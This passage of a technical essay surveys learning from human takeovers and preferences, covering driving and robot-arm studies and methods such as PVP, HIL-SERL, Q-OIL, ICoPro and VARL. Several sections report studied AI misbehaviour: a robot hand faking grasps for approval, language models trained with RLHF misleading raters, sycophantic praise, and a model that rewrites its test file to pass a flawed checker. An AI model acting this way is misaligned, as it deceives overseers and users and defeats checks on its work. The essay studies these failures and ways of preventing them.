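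The expert also learned from a reward, so the learner is reward-free only in that it never receives the reward directly. The same is true of a learner trained on simulated labels. Muslimani and Taylor's simulated teacher compares clips by their true reward, as does the one Xue and colleagues use for robot locomotion. Such labels take no human time, but they are available only for tasks that already have a reward function.

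## What the learned behaviour follows

A simulated teacher judges by a reward that the researchers know, so they can check whether the learner learned it. A real supervisor's intent isn't recorded, and the learner receives only button presses, choices and steering. These depend on what the person wants, but also on what they can see, what they usually do, how well they drive and how long they will wait.

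Suppose the supervisor of the 40 km car wants it to arrive promptly without endangering anyone. The car may learn to follow that intent. It may instead learn to follow the supervisor's approval, habits, skill level or patience, which agree with the intent most of the time but not always:

| What the car follows | A case where this parts from intent |
|---|---|
| Approval | The car passes cyclists too closely on the side the supervisor can't see, and still earns praise for a smooth drive. |
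| Habits | The supervisor drives slightly over the limit without thinking about it, and the car does the same outside a school. |
| Skill level | The supervisor merges badly into fast traffic, so the car does too. |
| Patience | The car waits correctly behind a stopped school bus until the supervisor gets bored and takes over. The car learns not to wait. |

### Takeovers follow stalled progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues measured when people lose patience. Eight people, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm on three handling tasks. They controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task with a success reward, and used its values to score the robot's and the people's actions.

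If people take over because of a single bad action, the robot's action should score unusually badly at that moment. In fact it scored almost the same as at other times. What differed was recent progress:

progress over k steps = V*(now) − V*(k steps ago)

Here V* is the reference policy's estimate of how good the robot's situation is. Before a takeover, V* had typically levelled off or fallen, and progress was lower than at other times for every participant and every task.

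The researchers then tried to predict takeovers in data they had set aside:

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Takeovers it caught | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as often as people took over | 8% | 8% |
| The current action is bad | 45% | 11% |
| Recent progress is poor | 61% | 18% |

Poor progress predicts takeovers better than bad actions do, though bad actions still predict them better than chance. Most predictions from either are false alarms, so much of what makes a person step in remains unexplained.

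Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If the researchers asked them to do this, the instructions partly explain the finding. Handling objects on a table also involves few sudden dangers. A safety driver heading for a parked van can't wait to see whether progress picks up, so driving probably produces more takeovers in response to a single action.

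The corrections were often poor. The researchers compared how many steps the task would still take after a person's action with how many it would take after the best action. The average ratio was 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections. Moments just before success can dominate such averages, because two wasted steps triple a remaining distance of one step. But corrections also did poorly on another measure, with 83% of takeovers making slower progress than the reference policy would have and 30% moving the robot further from its goal. Corrections were probably worse partly because people had to start from the robot's awkward position, while in demonstrations they could choose their own approach.

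People also tended to solve the task differently from the robot. In the states where people had intervened, the finished policies preferred other actions, which scored at least as well as the human ones. Since people and policies both succeeded on about 70–80% of attempts, Teegavarapu and colleagues think the two used different methods, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A supervisor sees only what the robot has done so far, and may interrupt a workable grasp from the right to begin one from the left.

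### What takeovers and silence tell the learner

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) labels the person's action as better than the one it overrules. In this study, the person's action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so PVP would have ranked the two actions wrongly in up to 30% to 48% of them. Cars trained with PVP learned to drive well, so people's corrections were presumably better in driving than in this study.

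RLIF penalises the step before a takeover, so it can learn from poor corrections as long as supervisors take over only when something has gone wrong. If they take over from a car that is waiting correctly behind a school bus, the car learns to overtake the bus, and more takeovers of this kind reinforce that behaviour.

The timing of interventions is unreliable even when something has gone wrong. *GAINS* showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, which is 33 steps at ten steps a second. Watching a video is less absorbing than holding the controls, so real takeovers may be more consistent.

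Peng and colleagues' assumption that people approve of behaviour when they don't intervene is harder to defend. If people wait for a stall before stepping in, they don't intervene during the stall itself, and they may never intervene in bad behaviour that doesn't slow the task down. For example, a car that follows a lorry too closely for two minutes still makes good progress, so the person may not intervene in any of the 1,200 steps.

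The effect on PVP's safety bound can be large. The earlier example assumed that the supervisor misses an undesired action on 1% of steps, which gave a bound of about 1.7 discounted undesired actions. If instead nine undesired actions precede each takeover and a takeover begins every 200 steps, the supervisor misses an undesired action on 4.5% of steps, and the bound rises to about 5.2.

Assumptions about takeovers also affect which learning method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested six methods with four real people and with three kinds of simulated supervisor. The simulated supervisor that reacted to bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, which copies corrections. With the one that reacted to poor progress, the six methods ranked in the same order as with the real people. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the test covered only six methods, two of them versions of the researchers'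 own.

### Earning approval by appearing to succeed

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by asking people which of two clips looked better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. People couldn't distinguish this from a real grasp from that camera angle, and the fake grasp was presumably easier to learn.

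Language models can do something similar, because a rater with a few minutes can't check everything in an answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. The reward came from a model of people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. After training, the share of answers that human evaluators approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, although correctness had barely changed. They accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence.

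A second experiment, on programming, had a similar result, with people accepting wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often. Its reward was a handwritten check that a program passed two simple tests, chosen because the evaluators tested programs in much the same way. The experiment therefore shows what happens when training targets the checks people make, but its reward didn't come from human labels.

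The story experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model answering the questions saw only the opening, which lacked the information needed to answer about 87% of them. Since this model could hardly learn to answer correctly, the main thing it could learn was to persuade.

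Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model, a prompt that asked for reasoning, and the full story for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward rose with it. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original paper shows how strong the effect is in normal training.

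The original result still shows what can happen when the judge can't check an answer and the model can't work it out. The robot hand's raters couldn't check what they were judging either.

### Agreement and flattery

Raters may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this worse. Recall that the best policy in RLHF multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), so a lower β lets the model stray further. Suppose a user has stated a false belief, and that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another. Then

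odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(reward gap / β)

where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. If the model agreed 20% of the time before training and the gap is 1, it agrees 40% of the time with β = 1 and 65% with β = 0.5. If the gap is −1, agreement falls to 8% with β = 1. So training on approval can reduce flattery as well as increase it, depending on which kind of answer the reward model prefers.

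Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggests something false. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement with the error more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Results vary widely between reward models. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), models that would otherwise have scored the right answer higher favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

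Finished chatbots flatter people too. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that a 2025 update made its chatbot too agreeable because the company had given short-term feedback too much weight. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports undeserved praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's responses about moral reasoning and 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. On economics and chemistry questions, Claude's rates were 1.3% and 0.3%. The difference could mean that models flatter most where nobody can easily prove them wrong, but it is also harder to judge there whether praise is deserved. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o leaned towards agreement and flattery on average across 30 tasks.

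None of these measurements shows that human labels caused the flattery, and some evidence suggests another cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Before any training on human preferences, models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects mostly appeared later, but it was already present after models had been trained to imitate example replies. In one family of models, training on preferences then reduced it. At least some of this behaviour therefore comes from imitation rather than from seeking approval.

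### Features that accompany good behaviour

A learner can also come to rely on something that merely accompanies good behaviour, an error researchers call causal confusion. The standard example is a driving policy trained to imitate recordings that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian for three seconds, recorded as 30 steps, the light is on for all but the first step. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on predicts nearly all the braking in the recordings. On the road, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

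More recordings of the same kind don't help, since the light and the braking occur together in all of them. A takeover helps because the supervisor brakes when the car fails to, which gives the learner an example in which braking was right although the light was off.

A reward model could learn to favour agreement in the same way. If users' claims are correct in 90% of the comparisons, and raters always prefer the accurate answer, a reward model that always favours agreement predicts 90% of the labels correctly. It also scores answers higher for agreeing with mistaken users, even though the raters made no errors.

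Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) raise this possibility after examining three sets of human preferences, but they don't test whether it happens in training. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

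| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters favoured agreement only weakly, and often when the user was right. This counts against the simple explanation that people always reward flattery. Chatbot Arena is the exception, as its voters favoured agreement most strongly on the invalid moral claims.

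### Feedback from people who misunderstand the world

People judge behaviour by what they think it will lead to. If they are wrong, even sincere, attentive feedback can mislead the learner. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, IJCAI 2026).

Participants helped a character called Elfie plan a route past cliffs to a cookie. Everyone had the same goal, but the researchers told some people that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. Participants gave three kinds of feedback: they chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and stopped Elfie with obstacles that forced a new plan. They never saw Elfie move, so they couldn't revise their beliefs about the ground by watching.

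The instruction shifted people's feedback by about one standard deviation in total. Between a third and just over half of that shift came from a change in their belief about how likely Elfie was to slip. The rest had other causes, possibly including a wish to do what the instruction seemed to suggest. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between comparisons, corrections and stops, so switching from labels to takeovers is unlikely to avoid the problem.

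A learner can wrongly infer a preference from behaviour that comes from a false belief. In the slippery version of the game, a step beside a hole carried a one-in-three chance of slipping towards it, a fall lost the player 100 points and each step lost 1. Someone who believes they are playing this version should accept a detour of about 33 steps to avoid one such tile. If the ground is actually firm and the learner's model assumes the person knows this, it will attribute the detour to a dislike of edges.

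Similarly, if the supervisor wrongly thinks that a road is icy and slows the car at every bend, the car may learn to drive slowly and keep doing so all summer.

The trial used a drastic instruction and a simple game, and most participants were students. Everyday misunderstandings are probably subtler, and the engineer is less likely to notice them.

### Whose intent, when supervisors disagree

The learning algorithm settles disagreements between supervisors, usually without anyone having decided how it should.

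When the reward is learned from comparisons, the agent's behaviour tends to follow the majority preference. If 60% of raters prefer route A to route B and 40% prefer B, the Bradley-Terry formula fits a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An agent that simply maximises this reward takes route A every time, even though 40% of raters prefer B. A rater who labels twice as many clips as another also has twice the weight in the fit.

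A policy that copies supervisors' actions can learn behaviour that none of them wanted. If half the supervisors steer 2 m to the left of a parked van and half steer 2 m to the right, a policy trained to minimise squared error averages the two and hits the van. Policies that can represent several options avoid this, but they still have to choose one.

With takeovers, the least tolerant supervisor has the most influence. Suppose one person takes over whenever the car comes within 30 m of a lorry, and another only within 10 m. Under RLIF, the second person's decision not to take over never offsets the penalties from the first, so the car learns to stay 30 m back. That may be good for following distances, but it is less good when one supervisor is simply impatient.

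What the agent learns therefore depends partly on who supervises it. Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. On invalid moral claims, these annotators leaned the opposite way from Chatbot Arena's voters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more because they share the misconception in the question. The results on moral claims fit this conjecture, but the overall figures don't clearly support it, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

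A reward model fits scores to people's ratings whether or not those ratings reflect a preference, and sometimes they may not. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in one dataset received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests that people asked to rate a routine reply may not care about it either way.

### When an agent can surpass its teacher

An agent that only copies people can still avoid their random mistakes. If a driver presses the wrong pedal on 2% of steps, but not on the same bends each time, a policy that always takes the driver's most common action in each situation makes none of those mistakes, though it does copy the ones the driver makes consistently.

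Peng and colleagues' cars completed fewer trips than the people who taught them and crashed more than twice as often. Yet the cars' average return under the simulator's reward was slightly higher (354 against 348), so judged by that reward alone, they drove about as well as the people.

An agent that learns from judgement can exceed its teacher's skill, but it is still limited by how well the teacher can judge. The backflipping robot and the agents trained by RLIF's suboptimal experts did things their teachers couldn't, because the person or program teaching them could tell better behaviour from worse.

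An agent can't reliably learn a behaviour from a supervisor who would misjudge it. Suppose the car finds a safer line through a bend, but the line looks alarming from the passenger seat. The supervisor takes over, PVP labels the safer line −1, and the car stops taking it. To keep using that line, the car would need evidence besides the supervisor's reaction, such as a record of near misses.

### Correcting the input during training

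A strong defence of human input is that people can correct visible faults as training continues. A supervisor who sees the car misbehave can correct it on the spot, whereas an engineer has to notice a faulty reward, rewrite it and train again. A takeover fixes, for example, the car that brakes only when the dashboard light is on. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, collecting labels throughout training prevented odd behaviour that appeared when labels were collected only at the start.

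*GAINS* reports that robots often return to bad states even after repeated corrections. It attributes this partly to overestimated Q values, a fault in the learning algorithm that better algorithms may fix.

Faults that the supervisor shares are harder to correct. More feedback averages out random errors but makes the system more likely to learn a consistent bias. If raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a dull right one 55% of the time, the majority of 100 comparisons will favour the wrong answer with a probability of about 82%. With 10,000 comparisons, this is practically certain.

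Mistaken beliefs can also prevent the experience that would correct them. Shaheen and colleagues accept that watching an agent act could teach people how the world works, but point out that a cautious supervisor may never let it try. Someone who believes the bend is icy slows the car every time, so they never see it take the bend safely at normal speed. People in the trial couldn't watch the results of their plans, so it is still unknown how often watching would correct their mistaken beliefs.

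A user's correction can cause a chatbot to make an error. Yao and colleagues found that when a user replied "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option, models trained as assistants switched to X on 61–100% of the questions they had first answered correctly. If a user mistakenly corrects such a model and then rates the new answer highly, the rating rewards the model for deferring to the user.

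Giving the judge better information helped in several of these cases. OpenAI's researchers corrected the robot hand's behaviour by adding lines to the scene to make depth easier to see, while people went on judging the clips. Chandna and colleagues kept a reward model based on human preferences and added the story to its input. These repairs support the defenders more than the promise of constant correction does, because they changed what the judge could see without replacing human judgement. But both required someone outside the training loop to discover what the judge was missing. For the car, a similar repair might be to show the supervisor the camera on the cyclists' side, but an engineer would do that only after learning that the car was passing too close.

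## How much of a reward remains

A car trained without a reward still ranks its actions, and that ranking is correct for some reward, even if nobody wrote that reward down. An engineer can sometimes infer this reward from the trained car. The inferred reward shows what the car learned from the labels and takeovers, and whether reward-free training removes the reward or only leaves it implicit.

### The reward implied by Q values

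If Q values are correct for the best policy, each one equals the reward for the step plus the discounted value of the best next action. When an action always leads to the same next state, the engineer can turn this equation round:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)

With γ below 1, every table of Q values is correct for exactly one reward function, and this formula gives it.

Take a chain of three states leading to a parked van, with γ = 0.9. The car drives itself through the first two. In the third, a person takes over and steers left onto clear road, while the car would have gone straight on and hit the van. Either way the run ends, so no later value counts. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) labels the person's action +1 and the overruled action −1, and runs TD learning without a reward term. If training fits the labels exactly, the values are:

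| State | Action | Q value | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car drives on | 0.81 | 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 |
| 2 | The car drives on | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 |
| 3 | The person steers left | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 3 | The car would have gone straight on | −1 | −1 − 0 = −1 |

The implied reward is zero where the person left the car alone and nonzero where the person acted. This is because PVP's TD loss is the square of the implied reward, so training pushes the implied reward towards zero everywhere, and only the labels keep it from reaching zero.

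The discounted total of the implied reward doesn't grow with the length of a takeover, unlike that of the +1 reward for human actions that Peng and colleagues tried and abandoned. If the person steers for 20 steps, each with a value of 1, the implied reward is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on every step but the last, where it is 1. The discounted total is 1, the same as for a one-step takeover.

PVP can also lead the car into danger because it favors places where the person once helped. Suppose the car could change lanes in the first state, onto a road where nobody has taken over. Every value on that road is 0, so the car would instead drive at the van and swerve, which is worth 0.81. Real supervisors take over in many places, so few roads would have values of 0.

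In PVP, the reward therefore comes from the supervisor's corrections instead of the engineer's code. Behaviour cloning, by contrast, learns a policy without Q values, and a policy alone doesn't determine a reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell (2000), describes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

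### The reward implied by a preference-trained model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) determines a reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. An answer's implied reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The implied reward is positive if training made the answer more likely and negative if less likely.

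Can training push such a reward too far? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the problem for ordinary reward models. They used one fixed reward model in place of human raters, trained a second on its labels, and optimised a policy against the second. For policies that RL had trained, the first model's score followed a curve of the form

score = d (a − b log d)

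where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a and b are constants. The score rises, peaks, and is back where it started once the policy has moved about 2.7 times as far as the peak.

DPO has no second reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar hump in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of three sizes to summarise online posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β each. GPT-4 then compared the results with human summaries. As the models moved further from the reference, their win rate first rose and then fell. With the loosest limits on this distance, the models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

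The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, deteriorated less, and hardly at all with one of the alternative losses. Small models also relied more on length, giving longer summaries a higher implied reward. A correction for length didn't solve the problem. GPT-4 judged the summaries, so part of the decline could reflect its preferences, but most human raters would presumably notice a large decline.

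Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the loss constrains the model. DPO compares only the two answers in each pair, so training can shift probability to answers that nobody rated. Suppose a model gives the preferred and rejected answers 40% each and everything else 20%, and training changes these to 20%, 5% and 75%. With β = 1, the new model predicts the rater's choice with 80% probability, so the loss falls. But the implied reward is −0.7 for the preferred answer and about +1.3 for each unrated answer, if their probabilities all grow in proportion.

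Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation, at least in preference training. Testing the implied reward on more comparisons may not reveal the problem. In the same experiments, its accuracy at ranking pairs of answers had little or no relation to the quality of the summaries. These experiments don't show how often over-optimisation happens with values learned from takeovers.

### What an explicit reward is good for

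Anyone can see that a crash penalty of 30 points makes a crash every 30 km acceptable. A network of Q values is harder to inspect. A learned reward model is also a network, but researchers can at least examine it separately from the behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports training networks to predict the true reward in simple gridworlds and Atari games, then checking which parts of the image affected their output. The networks often relied on surprising cues that would make their predictions unreliable if the environment changed. Good behaviour in the original environment could have hidden this flaw.

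An explicit reward also lets an agent plan by adding up rewards along routes it has never driven. PVP's implied reward is poorly suited to this, because a trip along the motorway and an hour of circling the block both score 0 if nobody ever took over on either route.

The best-known argument for explicit rewards is that they can be reused. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ...". In the article's driving example, an engineer uses recordings to learn how much weight drivers give to different features of a drive, and can then train a car on those weights without knowing exactly how the drivers steered.

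Suppose that ice on the road now makes the car slide into the van when it steers left in the third state of the chain. The old label still gives that action a value of 1, because the label is attached to the action rather than its outcome. A penalty for collisions would still be correct, and retraining with it would teach the car to steer in the first state instead.

*DrS* (2024), which describes a way to learn reusable rewards for robot tasks, also argues that a learned reward is useful even after the robot has a good policy. An engineer can use the reward to train a new policy when the physics changes. In some situations, this works better than transferring the old policy or fine-tuning it with a sparse reward.

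This argument assumes that engineers have the right reward, but they have only an estimate of it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested such estimates by freezing each learned reward and training a new agent on it. For a simulated running robot, giving the original agent more practice between rounds of labelling made that agent better but the new agents worse. This is probably because a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the clumsy behaviour that every new agent starts with.

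In a small gridworld, McKinney and colleagues found that the reward model gave high scores to places the original agent had rarely visited, and some new agents trained on it went there. Averaging five reward models prevented these failures. The study used artificial labels and simple tasks, so it doesn't show how often learned rewards fail to transfer, but it does show that one agent behaving well isn't enough evidence that its reward can be reused to train others.

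An engineer who needs a policy only for the environment where it was trained can discard the reward afterwards, as McKinney and colleagues accept. Ng and Russell's argument has little force for a delivery robot that will always use the same corridor, but more for a car company that changes its vehicles every few years.

### Success rewards return to robot learning

Many robotics researchers who train with human takeovers now include a success reward as well. An influential example is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, developed for tasks such as fitting a memory card into a computer. Training works as follows:

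1. A person operates the robot remotely to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes.
2. A classifier learns to distinguish them from camera images. It then gives the robot a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
3. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
4. The robot practises, and the person takes over when it gets stuck or into trouble. An RL algorithm learns from both, drawing half of each batch from the human data.

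The reward comes partly from labeled examples that a person supplies, but an engineer chose to give a reward of 1 for success and nothing for progress. For grasping tasks, the researchers also added a small penalty for using the gripper unnecessarily.

HIL-SERL gives human actions no special value. A correction gets a high Q value only if it leads to success, so the robot can abandon a clumsy correction once it finds something better. Discounting also makes the algorithm favour speed. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, success after 5.4 seconds is worth 0.58 at the start, compared with 0.38 for success after 9.6 seconds.

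Luo and colleagues compared the average times and success rates of HIL-SERL and policies that imitated people. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test, while the imitating policies succeeded in 49.7%. For most tasks, both had the same number of practice runs and about the same number of takeovers. Training took between one and two and a half hours for most tasks.

For three tasks, the researchers also tested what happens when part of the method is missing:

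| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation only | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| Success reward and 200 demonstrations, without takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without human help, the robot presumably never reached the reward often enough to learn from it. When it had help but no reward, it was limited by what people had shown it. Flipping an object needed no takeovers, which makes sense because a person can hardly correct a flip halfway through.

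Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The method also depends on how the person intervenes. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the Q values then become too high, especially early in training. The algorithm overestimates the robot's chance of success from its current position because a person has been completing the task.

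### What happens without the success reward

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods with and without a success reward on a real robot arm. Their own method, OHP-RL, combines the reward with a preference for the person's action over the robot's action it replaced. A separate network adjusts the weight of this preference in each state.

| Method | Success reward | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
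|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | no | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| HG-DAgger | no | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | yes | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| OHP-RL | yes | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Mo and colleagues take HACO's results as a sign that discarding the reward is a mistake in such tasks. But that can't fully explain HACO's results, since HG-DAgger also discards the reward and did far better. Adding a success reward doesn't guarantee a large improvement either, since HIL-SERL, which uses one, barely beat HG-DAgger on the sandbag.

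A more direct comparison is between OHP-RL with and without the part that learns from the reward. Removing that part lowered its success on the bell task from 100% to 34%.

In the same task, the robot should press the bell from above, because pushing from the side can tip it over. Robots trained without the preference tended to rush at the bell and slide sideways near it. The robot gets the success reward for any successful press, so information about the safe approach had to come from the operator's takeovers.

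### Q-OIL: a bonus that doesn't spread

HIL-SERL can take a long time to discover that a correction was useful, because the correction gains value only after the robot has succeeded from there. Q-OIL, the method by Teegavarapu and colleagues, adds a small bonus b to every step a person controls. Its two sets of Q values, which keep the bonus from spreading to earlier mistakes, have these targets:

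task target = r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic target = r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the success reward, a′ is the action the policy would take next, and b is 0 whenever the robot is in control.

Suppose a robot arm is stuck for two steps before a person corrects it, and no attempt has succeeded yet. If b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, learning a single set of Q values would eventually give the correction a value of 0.2 and the two stuck steps values of 0.18 and 0.16. Q-OIL also gives the correction a value of 0.2, but it gives both stuck steps a value of 0.

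The policy then maximises the optimistic values, with a weak pull towards copying the person:

policy loss = −Q_opt(s, a) − λ log π(a_h | s)

where λ is about 0.1. The bonus matters less as the robot takes over the work. If the person made a certain move once and the robot later made it nine times alone, the average bonus for that move is a tenth of b. Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus to vanish in the long run, leaving the success reward to decide, though a short training run may end before that happens.

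In simulation, four people each supervised six methods on two tasks, and Q-OIL did best. On three real tasks, including opening a shirt button, it achieved 10–50% higher success than the alternatives with almost 30% less human effort, but only one person supervised those runs.

The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained robot model on two tasks that need both arms. They compared it with the same approach without the bonus:

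| Task | Full success without bonus | Full success with Q-OIL | Human control without bonus | Human control with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The coffee figures come from ten trials each, so chance could explain much of that difference. The bottle figures come from 30 trials and are more convincing.

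Q-OIL helps less when the person correcting it is very good. With simulated experts that always succeeded, most methods learned quickly, and imitation was competitive. The success reward matters more when corrections are poor, because the algorithm then needs other evidence of which ones to keep.

Other recent methods also combine a success reward with takeovers. *GAINS* gives 10 points for success and subtracts 1 just before a takeover, and reports a success rate 22% higher than RLIF's. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robot close to human corrections only in the directions where people correct consistently. Its robots averaged 91.2% success over four tasks, compared with 57.5% for the best alternative. Three of the tasks used a success reward, and the fourth used a dense reward computed from camera images.

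### ICoPro: corrections for a flawed reward

A success reward is simple enough to be roughly right. ICoPro, by Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, is for cases where the engineer has a reward but doesn't fully trust it. It repeats three phases:

1. The agent acts, and a person reviews short recordings. In each one, the person can pick a state and name a better action, or leave the recording uncorrected.
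2. The agent adjusts its Q values to agree with all the corrections so far.
3. The agent trains on the flawed reward with TD learning while continuing to respect the corrections.

Both training phases use a margin loss:

margin loss = max [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_h)

where the maximum runs over all actions, and m(a) is 0 for the person's action and a fixed positive number for the others. Suppose the margin is 0.5, and the Q values are 0.6 for the person's choice of steering left and 0.9 for going straight on. The loss is 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.8. It reaches 0 only when steering left leads by at least 0.5.

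The margin loss only requires the human's action to have a Q value higher than those of the other actions by some margin, so the reward can still set the general level of the Q values. PVP's fixed labels don't allow this. Jiang and colleagues found that adding the reward to PVP made it worse in some Atari games, but that combining the reward with the human signal through a margin worked well.

In the third phase, ICoPro also applies the margin to states that nobody has corrected, using the action that an earlier copy of the network prefers. This keeps the policy from changing too abruptly and reduces how many corrections it needs. At most 1% of steps had labels.

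In the game Boxing, an agent that learned only from the reward scored 2, one that learned only from corrections scored 25, and ICoPro scored 62. The simulated labeller scored 66, but it had trained on the same reward for longer, so the experiment shows that corrections can speed up learning, not that they can fix a reward's errors. In another game, Alien, cloning the corrections did as well as ICoPro.

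The tests with people are more informative about errors in the reward. In a motorway simulator, the only reward was −1 for a crash, so a slow car that never hit anything would have been optimal. With fewer than 500 human corrections, ICoPro trained a car to drive fast and overtake others. It crashed in 22% of test runs, compared with 41% for a policy that cloned the same corrections. In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward didn't properly count rescued divers. ICoPro's agent rescued 3.2 divers per game, compared with 2.1 for the clone. In both tests, the corrections supplied a goal that the reward lacked, and learning from the reward as well gave better results than cloning the corrections alone.

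### A flawed checker with and without demonstrations

In July 2026, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested the combination on language models. Their method, VARL, trains a second model, called the discriminator, to distinguish demonstrations from the first model's answers. The first model's reward is

reward = checker's verdict × discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration

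where the verdict is 1 or 0. Demonstrations thus become part of a reward, which changes as the model changes.

One experiment used number puzzles in which the model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returned its solution with a file of tests, and the flawed checker ran whatever tests were in that file, so the model could pass by rewriting them. The researchers measured true accuracy with the original tests.

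| Training signal | True accuracy | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed checker alone | collapsed as cheating took over | over 96% |
| Demonstrations alone | hardly above the initial 20% | little |
| Both | 60% | 1% |

The combination nearly matched a model trained with a sound checker. Starting from a model that had imitated the demonstrations and penalising it for straying wasn't enough to prevent cheating.

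The theory behind the discriminator helps explain the difference. A perfect discriminator gives each type of answer a score equal to its share of the demonstrations, divided by the sum of that share and its share of the model's answers. One in ten demonstrations showed cheating. If 96% of the model's passing answers cheat, cheating scores 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.96), or about 0.09, while an honest pass scores 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.04), or about 0.96. Cheating spread briefly around the 30th training step, then nearly disappeared.

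By the same formula, once only 1% of passing answers cheat, cheating is rarer than in the demonstrations, and a perfect discriminator would reward it more than honesty. In theory, the model should then drift back towards cheating as often as the demonstrators did. It didn't in this experiment, but engineers can't assume it never will.

Multiplying the two signals also matters. If they were added, a cheating answer would still earn 1 point from the checker even when the discriminator had recognised it. Adding them led to much worse results on the puzzles.

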